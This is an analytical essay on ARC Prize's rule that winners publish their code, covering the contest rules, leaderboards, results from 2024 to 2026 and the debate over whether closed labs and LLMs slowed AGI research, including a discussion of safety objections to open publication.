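# ARC Prize's open-source requirement and Chollet and Knoop's case for open AGI research

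## What ARC Prize tests and what winners must publish

ARC Prize is an annual contest that pays for programs able to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems that most people find easy. François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched it on 11 June 2024. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. Knoop had co-founded Zapier, whose software connects other companies' web applications. Teams enter through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the founders' nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, sets the puzzles and pays the winners. Before receiving a prize, a team must publish its code and methods for anyone to use.

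Knoop came to the puzzles late. He ran product and engineering at Zapier until 2022, when he switched to AI research within the company. In *The ARC Prize*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he told Nathan Labenz that AI systems had been reaching human level on other benchmarks (standard tests) faster and faster, while progress on Chollet's was slowing. He took this as a sign that the field was missing something, and put $1 million of his own money into the prize pool.

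### The puzzles

Chollet designed the benchmark in 2019 around a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knows and how little experience it gets. He distinguishes this from skill, which is how well a system performs a task. By his definition, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that learns new skills efficiently, while OpenAI defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Knoop explained the difference to Labenz with games. Programs beat people at chess, Go and poker, but engineers needed new algorithms and new training data for each game, whereas a person can learn an unfamiliar card game to a decent standard in a few hours.

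An ARC puzzle is a small version of the unfamiliar card game. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. In puzzle 3aa6fb7a, one of the easiest in the public collection, the first input is a black seven-by-seven grid with light-blue Ls, each made of three squares. In the output, the Ls have not moved, but a dark-blue square fills the notch of each one to make a two-by-two block. A second pair shows the same change with the Ls turned in other directions. The solver then gets a test grid with Ls in new places and no output, and has to put a dark-blue square in every notch and change nothing else.

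A program receives these grids as tables of digits from 0 to 9. It gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt fails if even one square is wrong. The puzzles require little knowledge because Chollet restricts them to notions that a child of four or five has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. They are hard for a machine because each has a different rule, which Chollet tried to make one that nobody could have seen before. He concedes that he did not always succeed, and that some of the 2019 puzzles resemble each other.

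The benchmark has had two successors. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) kept the grids but chose puzzles in which several rules interact, a rule changes with context, or a symbol stands for something. It included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3, introduced in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the grid pairs with turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal, so players have to play to find out what counts as winning.

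### The rule of 2024 and the reasons for it

The organisers explained their publication rule one day after the launch. ARC Prize (2024) required winners to put "fully reproducible methods and code" into the public domain before claiming any money. If someone beat the benchmark in private, the contest would continue until somebody reproduced the work openly.

The stated purpose was to counterbalance closed research at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, whose secrecy the founders blame for slowing progress towards AGI. Knoop also gave a more practical reason on launch day, in the Dwarkesh Patel podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. Contestants usually hide their methods, because a good one is an advantage over the other teams. This may not matter much in a contest that ends after one round, but Knoop expected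 ARC to take years, and teams that kept quiet would spend those years rediscovering what others already knew. He planned to pay the yearly prizes at the end of November, spread the winners' methods from December to February, and start the next round with everybody at the level of the best result so far.

Earlier ARC contests, from 2020 onwards, did not require contestants to share code, and Knoop told Labenz that this limited what was known about past entries. He repeatedly said "I think" when describing the method then in first place, by a contestant named Jack Cole. The foundation also helped spread results. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, 2024) surveyed the top approaches from the first ARC Prize contest and reviewed the new open-source implementations.

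An early criticism of the open-source requirement was that a million dollars is very little compared with what a real step towards AGI would be worth, and the better a team's idea, the more the team gives up by publishing it. ARC Prize replied that the prize pool was meant to draw attention and get researchers to try new ideas, and that a small sum could have a large effect. The prize may well draw attention, but that does not explain why a team with a very valuable idea would publish it for the money.

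### The 2026 text, clause by clause

By 2026 the condition had grown into several clauses. ARC Prize's overview of the 2026 contest requires teams to put all code and methods they wrote themselves under a "permissive public domain license", such as CC0 or MIT-0. Under CC0 an author waives copyright as far as the law allows. MIT-0 keeps the copyright but lets anyone copy, change or sell the work without the credit that most open-source licences require. The 2025 rules have the same wording. In 2024 Knoop spoke more loosely of open-sourcing the code under a public-domain licence, and the organisers' list of changes for 2025 does not mention licences, so the substance of this clause goes back to the first contest.

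For other people's code and methods, the organisers require only an open-source licence that allows public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3. These licences carry conditions. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPLv3 program, for example, must release the source code on the same terms, so a winning entry as a whole may be open without being in the public domain. This clause is also in the 2025 rules. It is less clear what applied in 2024, when Knoop only agreed with Labenz's summary that teams could use pretrained models and licensed software if they had an appropriate licence.

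The most important change is that, since 2025, teams have had to publish their code before learning their official score. In 2024 teams submitted code until 10 November and then, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), had until 24 November to publish it. The standings during that contest came from the private evaluation set, the hidden puzzles that decide the prizes, so a team had a good idea of its result before choosing whether to publish for the prize or keep its code secret. The organisers presented the 2025 change as part of stronger open-source provisions. Interim standings now come from a second hidden collection, the semi-private set, from which a team can still guess its rank on the private set. The 2026 overview extends the rule to all three tracks of the contest: ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and papers.

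On its 2026 track page, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize says it will remove from the competition any participant who is eligible for a prize but does not open-source the solution. The organisers seem to have added this clause while preparing the 2026 contest, since it is missing from the 2025 rules and from an earlier draft of the 2026 page, in which the $425,000 first prize depended on meeting the open-source requirements and on an interview. The change is fairly small, because in 2024 they had already limited both the prizes and the final leaderboard to open entries. Under the 2026 rules, Grand Prize candidates also have seven days after the submission deadline to publish everything and attach it to a written account of the solution.

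### What the rule allows

None of these clauses mentions training data. This matters because nearly every strong entry can start from a model that a company has already trained. Many of these models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, but the company keeps the data and much of the training method to itself. The organisers accept such models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* (2024) named Meta's Llama 3 as an "open source" model that contestants could use, although Meta had not released its training data and its custom licence restricted use. A team can therefore satisfy the rule by publishing all the code it wrote, even if it built on Llama and nobody outside Meta could rebuild the system from scratch.

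ARC Prize uses a stricter definition of "open source" in its current testing policy, which covers scores outside the contest. The full solution needed to run the model must be public, and downloadable weights alone are not enough. Even this definition does not require anyone to show how they made the system.

Teams may also use closed models before they submit. The 2026 overview bars internet access during evaluation but doesn't restrict which tools teams use beforehand, for instance to write code or generate practice puzzles. The organisers settle disputes over such cases. They award prizes at their sole discretion and reserve the right to give more or fewer according to the "spirit of the prize". The open-source requirement applies only to official competitors, so anyone else can download and solve the public puzzles without publishing their methods.

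### Why entries run offline on modest hardware

Each team submits a program rather than answers, and Kaggle runs it on the hidden puzzles with no internet connection. In 2024 each program had up to 12 hours on a single P100, an old graphics processor, or 7.2 minutes for each of the 100 puzzles in the private set. Labenz and Knoop worked out that the P100's 16 gigabytes of memory would hold a language model of about eight billion parameters and not much more. The organisers doubled the computing power for 2025, to about $50 worth per submission.

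The limit on hardware follows from Chollet's definition. With unlimited computing power, a program could try enormous numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples, and score well without having learned anything efficiently. The limit also keeps the computing time that Kaggle donates within a budget. The ban on internet access protects the test. A program that uses a commercial model such as GPT or Claude has to send the puzzle to that company's servers, and the puzzle may then end up in someone's training data.

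This excludes every model that its owner offers only over the internet. The licence clause would exclude most of them anyway, since a team cannot publish a model that it only rents. In 2024 nobody knew how much this would handicap teams. Knoop guessed that a model of seven billion parameters and 10,000 lines of code would be enough to reach the target of 85% on the original puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams passed 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026 with open-source entries that run offline.

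### The separate leaderboard for commercial models

An obvious objection to these restrictions is that if the best systems cannot enter, the contest measures only what open AI can do on a small budget. A frontier lab might have a model that solves every puzzle, and the prize would still go unclaimed, which would look like evidence that machines cannot reason. Patel raised a version of this objection with the founders on launch day. He pointed out that the leading models were about a thousand times larger than Cole's, and wished for some way to test them too. Chollet agreed that what the biggest models could do was an open question.

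The organisers responded with a second leaderboard, first called ARC-AGI-Pub. It allowed internet access and any amount of computing, up to a cost of $10,000 per run, and carried no prizes. Teams reported scores on the public puzzles, which a model might have seen in training, so the organisers checked them against the semi-private set. ARC Prize set aside $150,000 towards teams' costs, at up to $2,500 for each new high score it could reproduce, and published the code for high scores. A team could rent a closed model but had to show what it had built around it. Labenz estimated that the cap allowed about $100 per puzzle, against one cent in the contest, but his one cent assumed that the team owned the processor. At the rental price Knoop quoted, $20 to $30 for 12 hours, the gap is closer to 400-fold than 10,000-fold.

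That arrangement has since split into two leaderboards. For the Verified Leaderboard, the foundation tests selected models, mainly commercial ones with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, and plots each score against its cost per task. It uses the semi-private puzzles, which the companies must agree not to retain. Anyone can post a result on the Community Leaderboard after a light review, and the foundation verifies only a few exceptional open-source submissions. The testing policy still caps each run at $10,000, though the cap does not seem to apply in every case. The foundation put the cost of GPT-6 Astra's result at $26,000 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

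The strongest commercial models' ARC results are public, but comparing them with the contest entries takes care because the two groups face different hidden puzzles and have very different budgets. The puzzle sets also differed in difficulty in 2024. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the public evaluation puzzles and 17% of the semi-private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers calibrated the sets against each other using tests on more than 400 people.

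The leaderboard does much less than the contest to encourage publication. A company with a closed model can get publicity from a high score without publishing its methods, while only those who publish can win prize money. The organisers intended that difference. They also predicted in 2024 that a conceptual breakthrough on the leaderboard for commercial models would "rapidly roll down" to the contest, because once people know something can be done, they find their own way to do it.

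## The argument that closed labs slowed AGI, and the objections

The founders' case for compulsory publication starts from Chollet's claim, made to Patel on launch day, that OpenAI had delayed AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had caused the leading labs to stop publishing, whereas four years earlier they had openly shared all their best results. He said it had also set off hype around large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chollet called LLMs "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" because they drew in people and money that could have gone to other ideas.

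People who repeat Chollet's claim of a 5-10 year delay tend to drop one of its two causes. In a common version, he blames only LLMs. JWS (2024), a pseudonymous blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead linked the delay only to the end of open publishing in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*.

Knoop, who spoke just before Chollet, also complained about secrecy. He said OpenAI's GPT-4 paper had no technical detail and Google's Gemini paper did not explain how the model handled very long inputs. Two weeks later, in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* (2024), he listed the open papers that had led to GPT. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published a network that turns one sequence into another, such as a sentence into its translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, of Jacobs University in Germany, added attention,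 which lets a network look back at the most relevant parts of its input. Google researchers then built the transformer around attention, and Alec Radford and Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, used it for GPT. Knoop said this work, which took six or seven years, could only have happened because everyone published.

The history partly supports him. Bahdanau's step came from outside the companies, and Google could use it because it was public. But the other steps all happened at Google or OpenAI, and Sutskever took some of the knowledge with him when he changed employers. Hiring can therefore spread ideas between closed labs too, though only to labs that can afford the people who have them.

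### The premises

Put together, the founders' remarks make an argument with four premises:

1. AGI needs new ideas, and making LLMs larger will not be enough.
2. New ideas come from many people who explore different directions and build on each other's results.
3. Secrecy and crowding into LLMs both reduce that exploration.
4. OpenAI caused the secrecy and the crowding.

If all four are true, OpenAI delayed AGI, but they don't show by how much, and Chollet offered no calculation for his estimate of 5-10 years. If, as he said, labs still published everything four years before the interview, then even a complete halt in research since then would have delayed AGI by four years at most. His estimate must therefore include delays that had not happened yet, which makes it a forecast. JWS, who largely agreed with Chollet about LLMs, advised readers not to take the number too literally.

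As evidence for the effect of crowding, Chollet compared the field today with 2015 and 2016. He said there were "like a thousand times fewer people" in AI then, but progress was faster because they tried more directions. This is hard to assess without a measure of progress, and the headcount weakens his argument. If the field did grow a thousandfold and 99% of its researchers now work on LLMs, the remaining 1% would still be ten times as many people as the whole field had in 2015. Chollet needs to show that the number of people exploring other directions fell, or that they became less productive, not just that their share of the field shrank.

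Knoop's investment figures have the same gap. He told The Cognitive Revolution that LLM start-ups received $20 billion in 2023, while start-ups working on new architectures and learning algorithms got perhaps a couple of hundred million. He called this a ratio of 20 to 1, though his numbers give about 100 to 1. Neither ratio shows whether the second group would have received more without the LLM boom.

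The two founders also differed on who was to blame. Chollet said OpenAI had "single-handedly changed the game". On its home page in 2024, ARC Prize blamed "strong market incentives" and no particular company, and Knoop told Sequoia Capital that competition and the commercial success of LLMs had pushed labs to keep their research secret. Knoop's version seems more plausible, but it weakens the charge against OpenAI. If a profitable LLM was enough to make labs secretive, another company would probably have set off the same change eventually, and OpenAI is responsible only for making it happen earlier.

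### What compulsory publication can fix

The open-source requirement addresses secrecy, but only among teams that want the prize. It doesn't directly address crowding, since a team can build its entry on an LLM and publish that. The founders' remedy for crowding is the puzzles. Chollet wanted researchers to look at them, wonder why LLMs did so badly at such simple tasks, and try something else. Knoop hoped publicity would bring in outsiders, because most people who had worked on ARC came from fields such as mechanical engineering, physics and video-game programming.

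Publication can even make crowding worse. Chollet explained to Patel how a benchmark becomes popular: one group publishes a breakthrough, and others notice and write follow-up papers trying to beat it. The rush into LLMs began in much the same way. Knoop switched to AI research after a January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets an LLM to work through a problem in steps. He also recalled that in the 2020 ARC contest, whenever someone raised the top score by three or four points, almost everyone else caught up within days. He was praising this effect, which does save people from duplicating work. But if a contest brings everyone up to the best published method each winter, they also have a reason to start from that method.

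### Whether LLMs were a wrong turning

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of AGI. Knoop thought in 2024 that existing model architectures might already be "within spitting distance" of AGI under OpenAI's definition, which is about economically valuable work. By that definition, the LLM boom brought AGI closer. The founders' claim of a lost decade makes sense only under Chollet's definition, which is about learning efficiently. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz rejected the related claim that progress had stalled. He had used LLMs intensively for three years and found their improvement in reasoning "ultimately unmistakable".

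Patel argued that LLMs were making progress even by Chollet's standard. His best example was Gemini 1.5, which had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after its developers gave it a dictionary and a grammar book. Hardly any of that language could have been in its training data, so the model seemed to have picked up a new skill from a small amount of material. Chollet replied that it had probably reused a template from its vast training data. If LLMs could learn like that, he said, they would do well on ARC, where each puzzle is far simpler than a language.

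That is a fair challenge, but it relies heavily on ARC. An LLM could be bad at coloured grids for reasons that have little to do with learning in general, and Chollet was guessing about the training data when he explained the translation result.

Patel then brought up friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed that larger models would not be enough, but thought the missing part, slow and deliberate reasoning, would be fairly easy to add to an LLM. Chollet thought reasoning was the hard part and memory the easy one. Both men treated this as an empirical question, and the evidence soon began to favour Patel's friends. In December 2024 the foundation tested o3-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It was made by OpenAI, the company Chollet had accused of holding the field back, and it built on the kind of model he had called an off-ramp. In a statement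 on the US government's AI Action Plan, ARC Prize (2025) described the result as a "discontinuous advancement in AI capabilities" and credited the model with a sudden improvement in generalisation.

Chollet's own plan for AGI is also hard to reconcile with the term "off-ramp", because it relies on deep learning, the technology behind LLMs. He wants to combine deep learning with program search, in which a computer tries many short programs until one fits the examples. Search alone is far too slow because the number of possible programs grows so quickly, so a deep learning model would be used to choose which programs to try first. Chollet told Patel that a good solution to ARC would probably use some aspects of LLMs, so at least some of the work on LLMs went into something he needed.

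An early attempt at ARC shows why the credit is hard to divide. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs, checked them against the examples, and kept those that worked. On the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS argued that Greenblatt had done the hard part by writing the prompts, finding a better way to represent the grids, and building the code around the model. Greenblatt called this "extremely implausible" and replied that the same method would solve almost nothing with GPT-2 or GPT-3, because those models could barely program. He is surely right that the model mattered, and hundreds of researchers had spent years improving it. But GPT-4o did poorly without the search around it, which supports a weaker version of JWS's point.

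### Money, chips and secrecy

The LLM boom also helped other approaches. When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked why ARC might be solved now after years without a solution, Knoop conceded that engineers had gained several years of experience with large deep learning systems and that computing had become cheaper. In a side project, he was using automated search to find new network architectures. The idea was old, but academics had never been able to run it at full scale, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that the growth of LLMs might have made it affordable. Nobody in these discussions estimated whether these benefits outweighed the attention the boom took away from alternatives.

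A lab also has less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model if its competitors can read how it was made. If secrecy is what makes such spending worthwhile, forcing labs to publish might increase sharing but reduce the amount of research to share. The founders can answer that Google paid for the transformer and published it anyway, but Google did that in 2017, before anyone knew how much money the method would make. Knoop himself expected labs to become more secretive because their discoveries now had a known market value.

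The case for openness is stronger for the kind of research ARC Prize wants to attract. Knoop thinks prizes work best when one person or a small team could come up with the missing idea, and when others can quickly check it and build on it. A team like that does not need to recover the cost of a data centre, so it can do the work without secrecy, though it may still want to sell its idea.

### The safety objection

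So far both sides have assumed that reaching AGI sooner is good. Chollet told Patel that the goal of the prize was to accelerate progress towards AGI, and JWS responded by asking, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has, what happens if we succeed. If AGI could escape human control, a delay of 5-10 years would be welcome, and publishing the missing idea could be a serious mistake.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, shares this worry even though he agrees with Chollet that LLMs will probably level off. In a reply to JWS, he compared AGI to a species of extremely capable aliens who are almost certain to reach Earth at some unknown date. A scientist mistakes some dots in the sky for the aliens' ships, but the dots, which stand for LLMs, turn out to be meteors. Byrnes argued that people would learn nothing from the mistake about when the aliens will arrive or whether they will be friendly,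 so it is no reason to stop preparing. JWS did not accept that anyone knew the aliens were coming, and thought that without LLMs as a guide nobody could say what to prepare for.

This disagreement affects how much a delay would be worth. Byrnes believes there is useful work to do now, such as planning for AGI that resembles the human brain and building institutions that help companies and governments cooperate. If he is right, extra years would make AGI safer, but if JWS is right that we know too little to prepare, many of those years would be wasted.

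Labenz had a more specific concern about ARC. In his introduction to the episode with Knoop, he imagined a system that solved the puzzles with one cent's worth of computing. He guessed it would be too small to hold the understanding of human values that a large LLM such as Claude picks up from its training text. Safety theorists used to worry about such machines, which are very good at reaching a goal but cannot tell when to stop. Labenz hoped the winner would be a hybrid, with powerful problem-solvers inside a larger system that understands what people want. But the contest's hardware limits favour small programs, and once the code is public, anyone can run and modify it.

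A winning ARC entry is still a long way from AGI. Chollet said that even a proper solution would probably not be AGI, only a "huge milestone". The danger therefore lies mostly in what others might build from the published idea, and more important ideas are more dangerous to publish.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. The long-term effects are more complicated, partly because they depend on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to hurry, since many of them will die before AGI can help them. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would see little harm in a delay of a few years, but a catastrophe could destroy nearly everything they value.

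Whether openness is good also depends on what people disclose. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and developers' goals is plausibly good for both present and future people. He is more worried about openness in science and source code, because it could leave several developers nearly tied when advanced AI arrives. A developer who stopped to make a system safer would then lose the race, and the winner might be someone who had skipped every precaution that cost time or performance. ARC Prize requires this second kind of openness, about code and methods.

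Bostrom's argument does not favour complete secrecy either. In a post that drew on his analysis, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called both extremes "really bad". It proposed deciding separately whether to share technical information, such as papers and code, and strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. The open-source requirement instead treats all prize-winning code alike.

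### Knoop's reply and the California bill

Knoop rejected the safety objection. He told Sequoia Capital that fear of superintelligence rested on a "mythical story of a very bad outcome", which people had reached by reasoning without evidence. He said regulators should look at what systems can and can't do, then decide what to allow. He argued that acting earlier would cut off good futures, especially while the field still lacked the ideas it needed to reach useful AGI. He expected AGI to arrive in steps, with time after each one for society to change its mind.

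Knoop took the same position on SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it would have required their developers to publish and follow written safety protocols, and to take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable catastrophic harm. Knoop was one of 228 signatories of *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which warned Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and called for regulation based on evidence. Another signatory, Nvidia researcher Siddhartha Jain, added that open-source developers relied on models from large companies, which would find it too risky to keep releasing them. ARC contestants also rely on such models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

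Knoop's policy makes sense for a product that a company runs on its own servers, because a regulator who sees harm can order the company to stop. It works much less well for published code, because nobody can take back a program that thousands of people have copied, and a regulator who waits to see what it does has few options left. Knoop has to answer that no single release will be dangerous enough for this to matter. That may be true if AGI arrives in small steps, but it is a prediction about AGI, and he had asked policymakers not to rely on such predictions.

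The bill would also have forced the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and Bostrom considers openness about safety the most clearly beneficial kind. Knoop could consistently oppose the bill because of the liability it would have imposed. Still, he was opposing a bill that required this disclosure while asking contestants to disclose the kind of information Bostrom worries about.

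### The founders' later views

In June 2025, Knoop still held that a lack of ideas, not of computing power, was holding back AGI, according to TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025). In the July statement from ARC Prize, he said, "The more openness, the stronger our innovation environment." The foundation also welcomed the US government's support for open-source AI and independent testing.

Byrnes noted in 2024 that Chollet had earlier expected AGI between 2038 and 2048. In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate to about five years, or around 2030. OpenAI may still have caused a delay, because AGI might have come even sooner with more sharing. But if closed research and LLM hype had slowed progress as much as Chollet said in 2024, one would expect his forecast to get later as both continued.

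In January 2025 Chollet and Knoop started Ndea, a private lab that works on combining deep learning with program search, the approach Chollet had described to Patel. The contest's publication rule does not cover Ndea. If Ndea finds an idea that brings AGI much closer, it will have the same commercial reason for secrecy that Knoop saw at OpenAI and Google.

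## What three contests show about compulsory publication

ARC Prize has finished three contests since 2024. Their results show who published for the money and what other teams did with the code, but it is harder to tell how much this sped up research.

| Year | Benchmark | Teams | Papers | Best prize-winning entry | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 47 | The ARChitects, 53.5% | $25,000 |
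| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 90 | NVARC, 24.03% | $25,000 |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 | 708 | Fields Model, 91.25% | $75,000 |

The numbers of teams and papers for 2026 also include the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

### Paying teams to publish

The best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, according to ARC Prize (2024). MindsAI, a team of Jack Cole, Michael Hodel and Mohamed Osman, scored the 55.5% but decided not to publish its code. That made the team ineligible, and the ARChitects won with 53.5%.

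MindsAI gave up $25,000, or about $8,300 per member. A team should publish if the prize and the reputation it gains by publishing are together worth more to it than being the only team with the method, so MindsAI apparently valued being the only one at more than $25,000. According to VoiceRank's summary of *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Osman similarly said that $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the team's full pipeline.

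V could plausibly exceed that. The organisers had promised to repeat the contest until someone reached 85%, which would win a much larger Grand Prize. If a later prize were worth $500,000, a head start would be worth more than $25,000 if it raised the team's chance of winning by over five percentage points. By the time of the interview, MindsAI had also joined Tufa Labs, a new research company in Zurich, and a company that takes on a team may want to keep the team's methods private.

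This is a small version of the objection that the prize is tiny compared with the value of AGI. After MindsAI's refusal, ARC Prize conceded part of the objection, writing that its incentive to publish was "not quite compatible" with well-funded start-ups. In a later post, it counted at least eight organisations, including Tufa Labs, working on the puzzles with more than $1 million in funding each. The first prize was less than 2.5% of each organisation's funding.

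The prize worked better on the five teams ranked below MindsAI, which all published their work for between $5,000 and $25,000 each. But even the winners held back a model. In their account of the 2025 contest, the ARChitects (2025) disclosed that their late entry in 2024 had scored 56.5%, more than MindsAI, but did not count. They did not publish that model, and it gave them a head start in 2025. The rule covers only the winning entry, so a team can comply fully and still keep its best work private.

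In 2025 MindsAI did publish, coming third with 12.64% and receiving $5,000, a fifth of what it had turned down. It probably did so because V had fallen. Other teams now used similar methods, and Cole and Osman had described their own in a paper that June. MindsAI also had more to lose by keeping its code secret. In 2024 it could do that and still have a verified record to show investors, but under the 2025 rules it would have lost the official score as well. More money cannot be the reason, because the first prize was still $25,000 and ARC Prize's interim standings had already put the team third.

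Another team may have refused to publish in 2025. Giotto.ai led the same interim standings with 27.08%, yet it is not among the five winners, and the results announcement by ARC Prize (2025) does not mention it. A worse result on the private puzzles is unlikely to explain its absence, because Giotto.ai would have had to lose more than 20 points to drop out of the top five, and the three teams that appear in both lists lost between 0.4 and 5.4. Giotto.ai probably failed to meet one of the conditions for a prize, which included publication.

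NVARC, the 2025 winner, had different reasons to publish. Its members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, work for Nvidia, which makes most of its money from the processors that run AI. Nvidia loses little when others copy a method that needs its processors, and it gains publicity. NVIDIA (2025) promoted the win on its developer site as a breakthrough in "scalable, economical AGI-style reasoning". V is therefore close to zero for Nvidia, and $25,000 would hardly affect its decision to publish.

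By 2026 the prizes were large enough to matter to most small teams. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and won what EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) called the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Chen received roughly $450,000 in score and paper prizes, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, or 18 times what MindsAI had given up. The four teams above 85% shared a further $150,000 bonus. ARC Prize had originally offered this bonus to the first eligible team to pass 85%, which would have given teams a reason to hide their methods until they reached that score. With a shared bonus, a team loses less when a rival succeeds, though only if teams know in advance that they will share it.

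The organisers also began paying teams to publish their work midway through a contest. Tufa Labs, the company that took in MindsAI, was one of three winners of the first such prize on ARC-AGI-3, with an agent named The Duck. In December it won that competition with 72.56%, which is some evidence that a team can publish early without losing its lead. It also came second on ARC-AGI-2. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

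### What teams borrowed from one another

Test-time training, the most influential method of the first two contests, spread without compulsory publication. A program using this method adjusts a language model to each new puzzle before trying to solve it. If a puzzle has three example pairs, the program can hide the output of one, have the model predict it from the other two, and correct the model's parameters when the prediction is wrong. It repeats this with other pairs and with rotated or recoloured copies, then gives the adjusted model the real test grid.

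Chollet's report on the 2024 contest credited MindsAI with pioneering this approach and inspiring others, even though the team had withheld its code. According to the report, MindsAI trained a Salesforce language model on public and synthetic puzzles, then trained it again on each hidden puzzle. Other teams had heard about the approach much earlier. When MindsAI passed 40% in July 2024, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* directed readers to an interview in which the team discussed it.

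MindsAI's secrets were therefore mostly code, data and details. The next year, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) disclosed some of these and measured the parts of the method separately. Having the model solve several altered copies of a puzzle, reversing the alterations and taking a vote among the answers made the score on private puzzles 2.6 times as high. Test-time training tripled it again, to nearly eight times the original score. With those numbers, other teams in 2024 would have known where to put their effort. Yet the ARChitects came within two points of MindsAI without them, so the idea itself seems to have mattered more than the code.

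Hodel had also helped his rivals by publishing RE-ARC, a set of programs that produce unlimited new examples of the original training puzzles. The ARChitects trained on it. Researchers at MIT and Cornell worked together even more closely during the 2024 season. The MIT group had studied test-time training. The Cornell group had asked a language model to write programs that generate new puzzles, then used the results to train two kinds of solver, one that writes a program for the rule and one that predicts the grid directly. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), their combined system scored 47.5% on the leaderboard that allowed internet access. Their papers won $50,000 and $20,000, and the larger award was more than that year's prize for the best score.

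NVARC's use of the ARChitects' method is the clearest case of one year's winner building on another's work. The ARChitects had a language model write the answer grid square by square. At each square the model gives every colour a probability, and the program keeps extending every partly filled grid whose overall probability stays above a cut-off, which was 17% in 2024. At most five complete grids can pass that cut-off, since the probabilities cannot total more than 100%. The program then rotates or recolours the puzzle, uses the model to calculate each candidate's probability in each version, and multiplies the results, because a correct answer should be likely in every version. A grid rated 30% in two versions scores 0.09 and beats one rated 60% and 10%, which scores 0.06.

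NVARC kept the general design, including test-time training, but used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its main addition was training data. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that NVARC generated synthetic puzzles on a large scale and trained on 3.26 million altered samples. The ARChitects had also tried generating synthetic puzzles in 2025, but only one in 50 to 100 seemed new and interesting enough, and a collection of 150 did not help much, so they dropped the idea. Chollet and Knoop hope open research will lead to just this kind of progress, in which a second team takes a published method and supplies a part that its inventors could not get to work.

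A team that publishes also risks helping a rival beat it. The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%, behind a team that had built on their work. If they would otherwise have won, publishing cost them $15,000 that year, the difference between the first and second prizes. They had received $25,000 for publishing the year before, so even then they gained $10,000 overall.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) in turn built on NVARC's system. It added a solver that, unlike NVARC's, uses no neural network and searches for short programs that describe the examples. This solver needs less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles, so Case and Danger gave the rest of the 12 hours to NVARC's whole published system. The combination scored 31.53%.

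The addition may not have helped much. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model repeatedly and got an average of 28.96%, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points across identical set-ups. Case and Danger's result is 2.6 points above that average, or 1.3 standard deviations, so the difference could be luck. Nguyen and Trinh raised the average to 33.06% by training the model further on 1,920 real puzzle records and making better use of the processors. They also built 95,993 synthetic puzzles, but no version trained on them did better than the one trained on real puzzles alone. The ARChitects also listed what had failed for them. The rule does not require teams to publish such failures, but knowing about them can save others months.

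Small recursive models spread even faster. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper prize in 2025, built on an earlier design called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It starts with a rough answer and improves it in up to 16 rounds, keeping a scratchpad between them. With only seven million parameters, it solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Another researcher, R. McGovern, combined it with test-time adaptation, and NVARC put parts based on it into its winning 2025 entry. Those parts probably helped little, since NVARC's language model scores about as well by itself.

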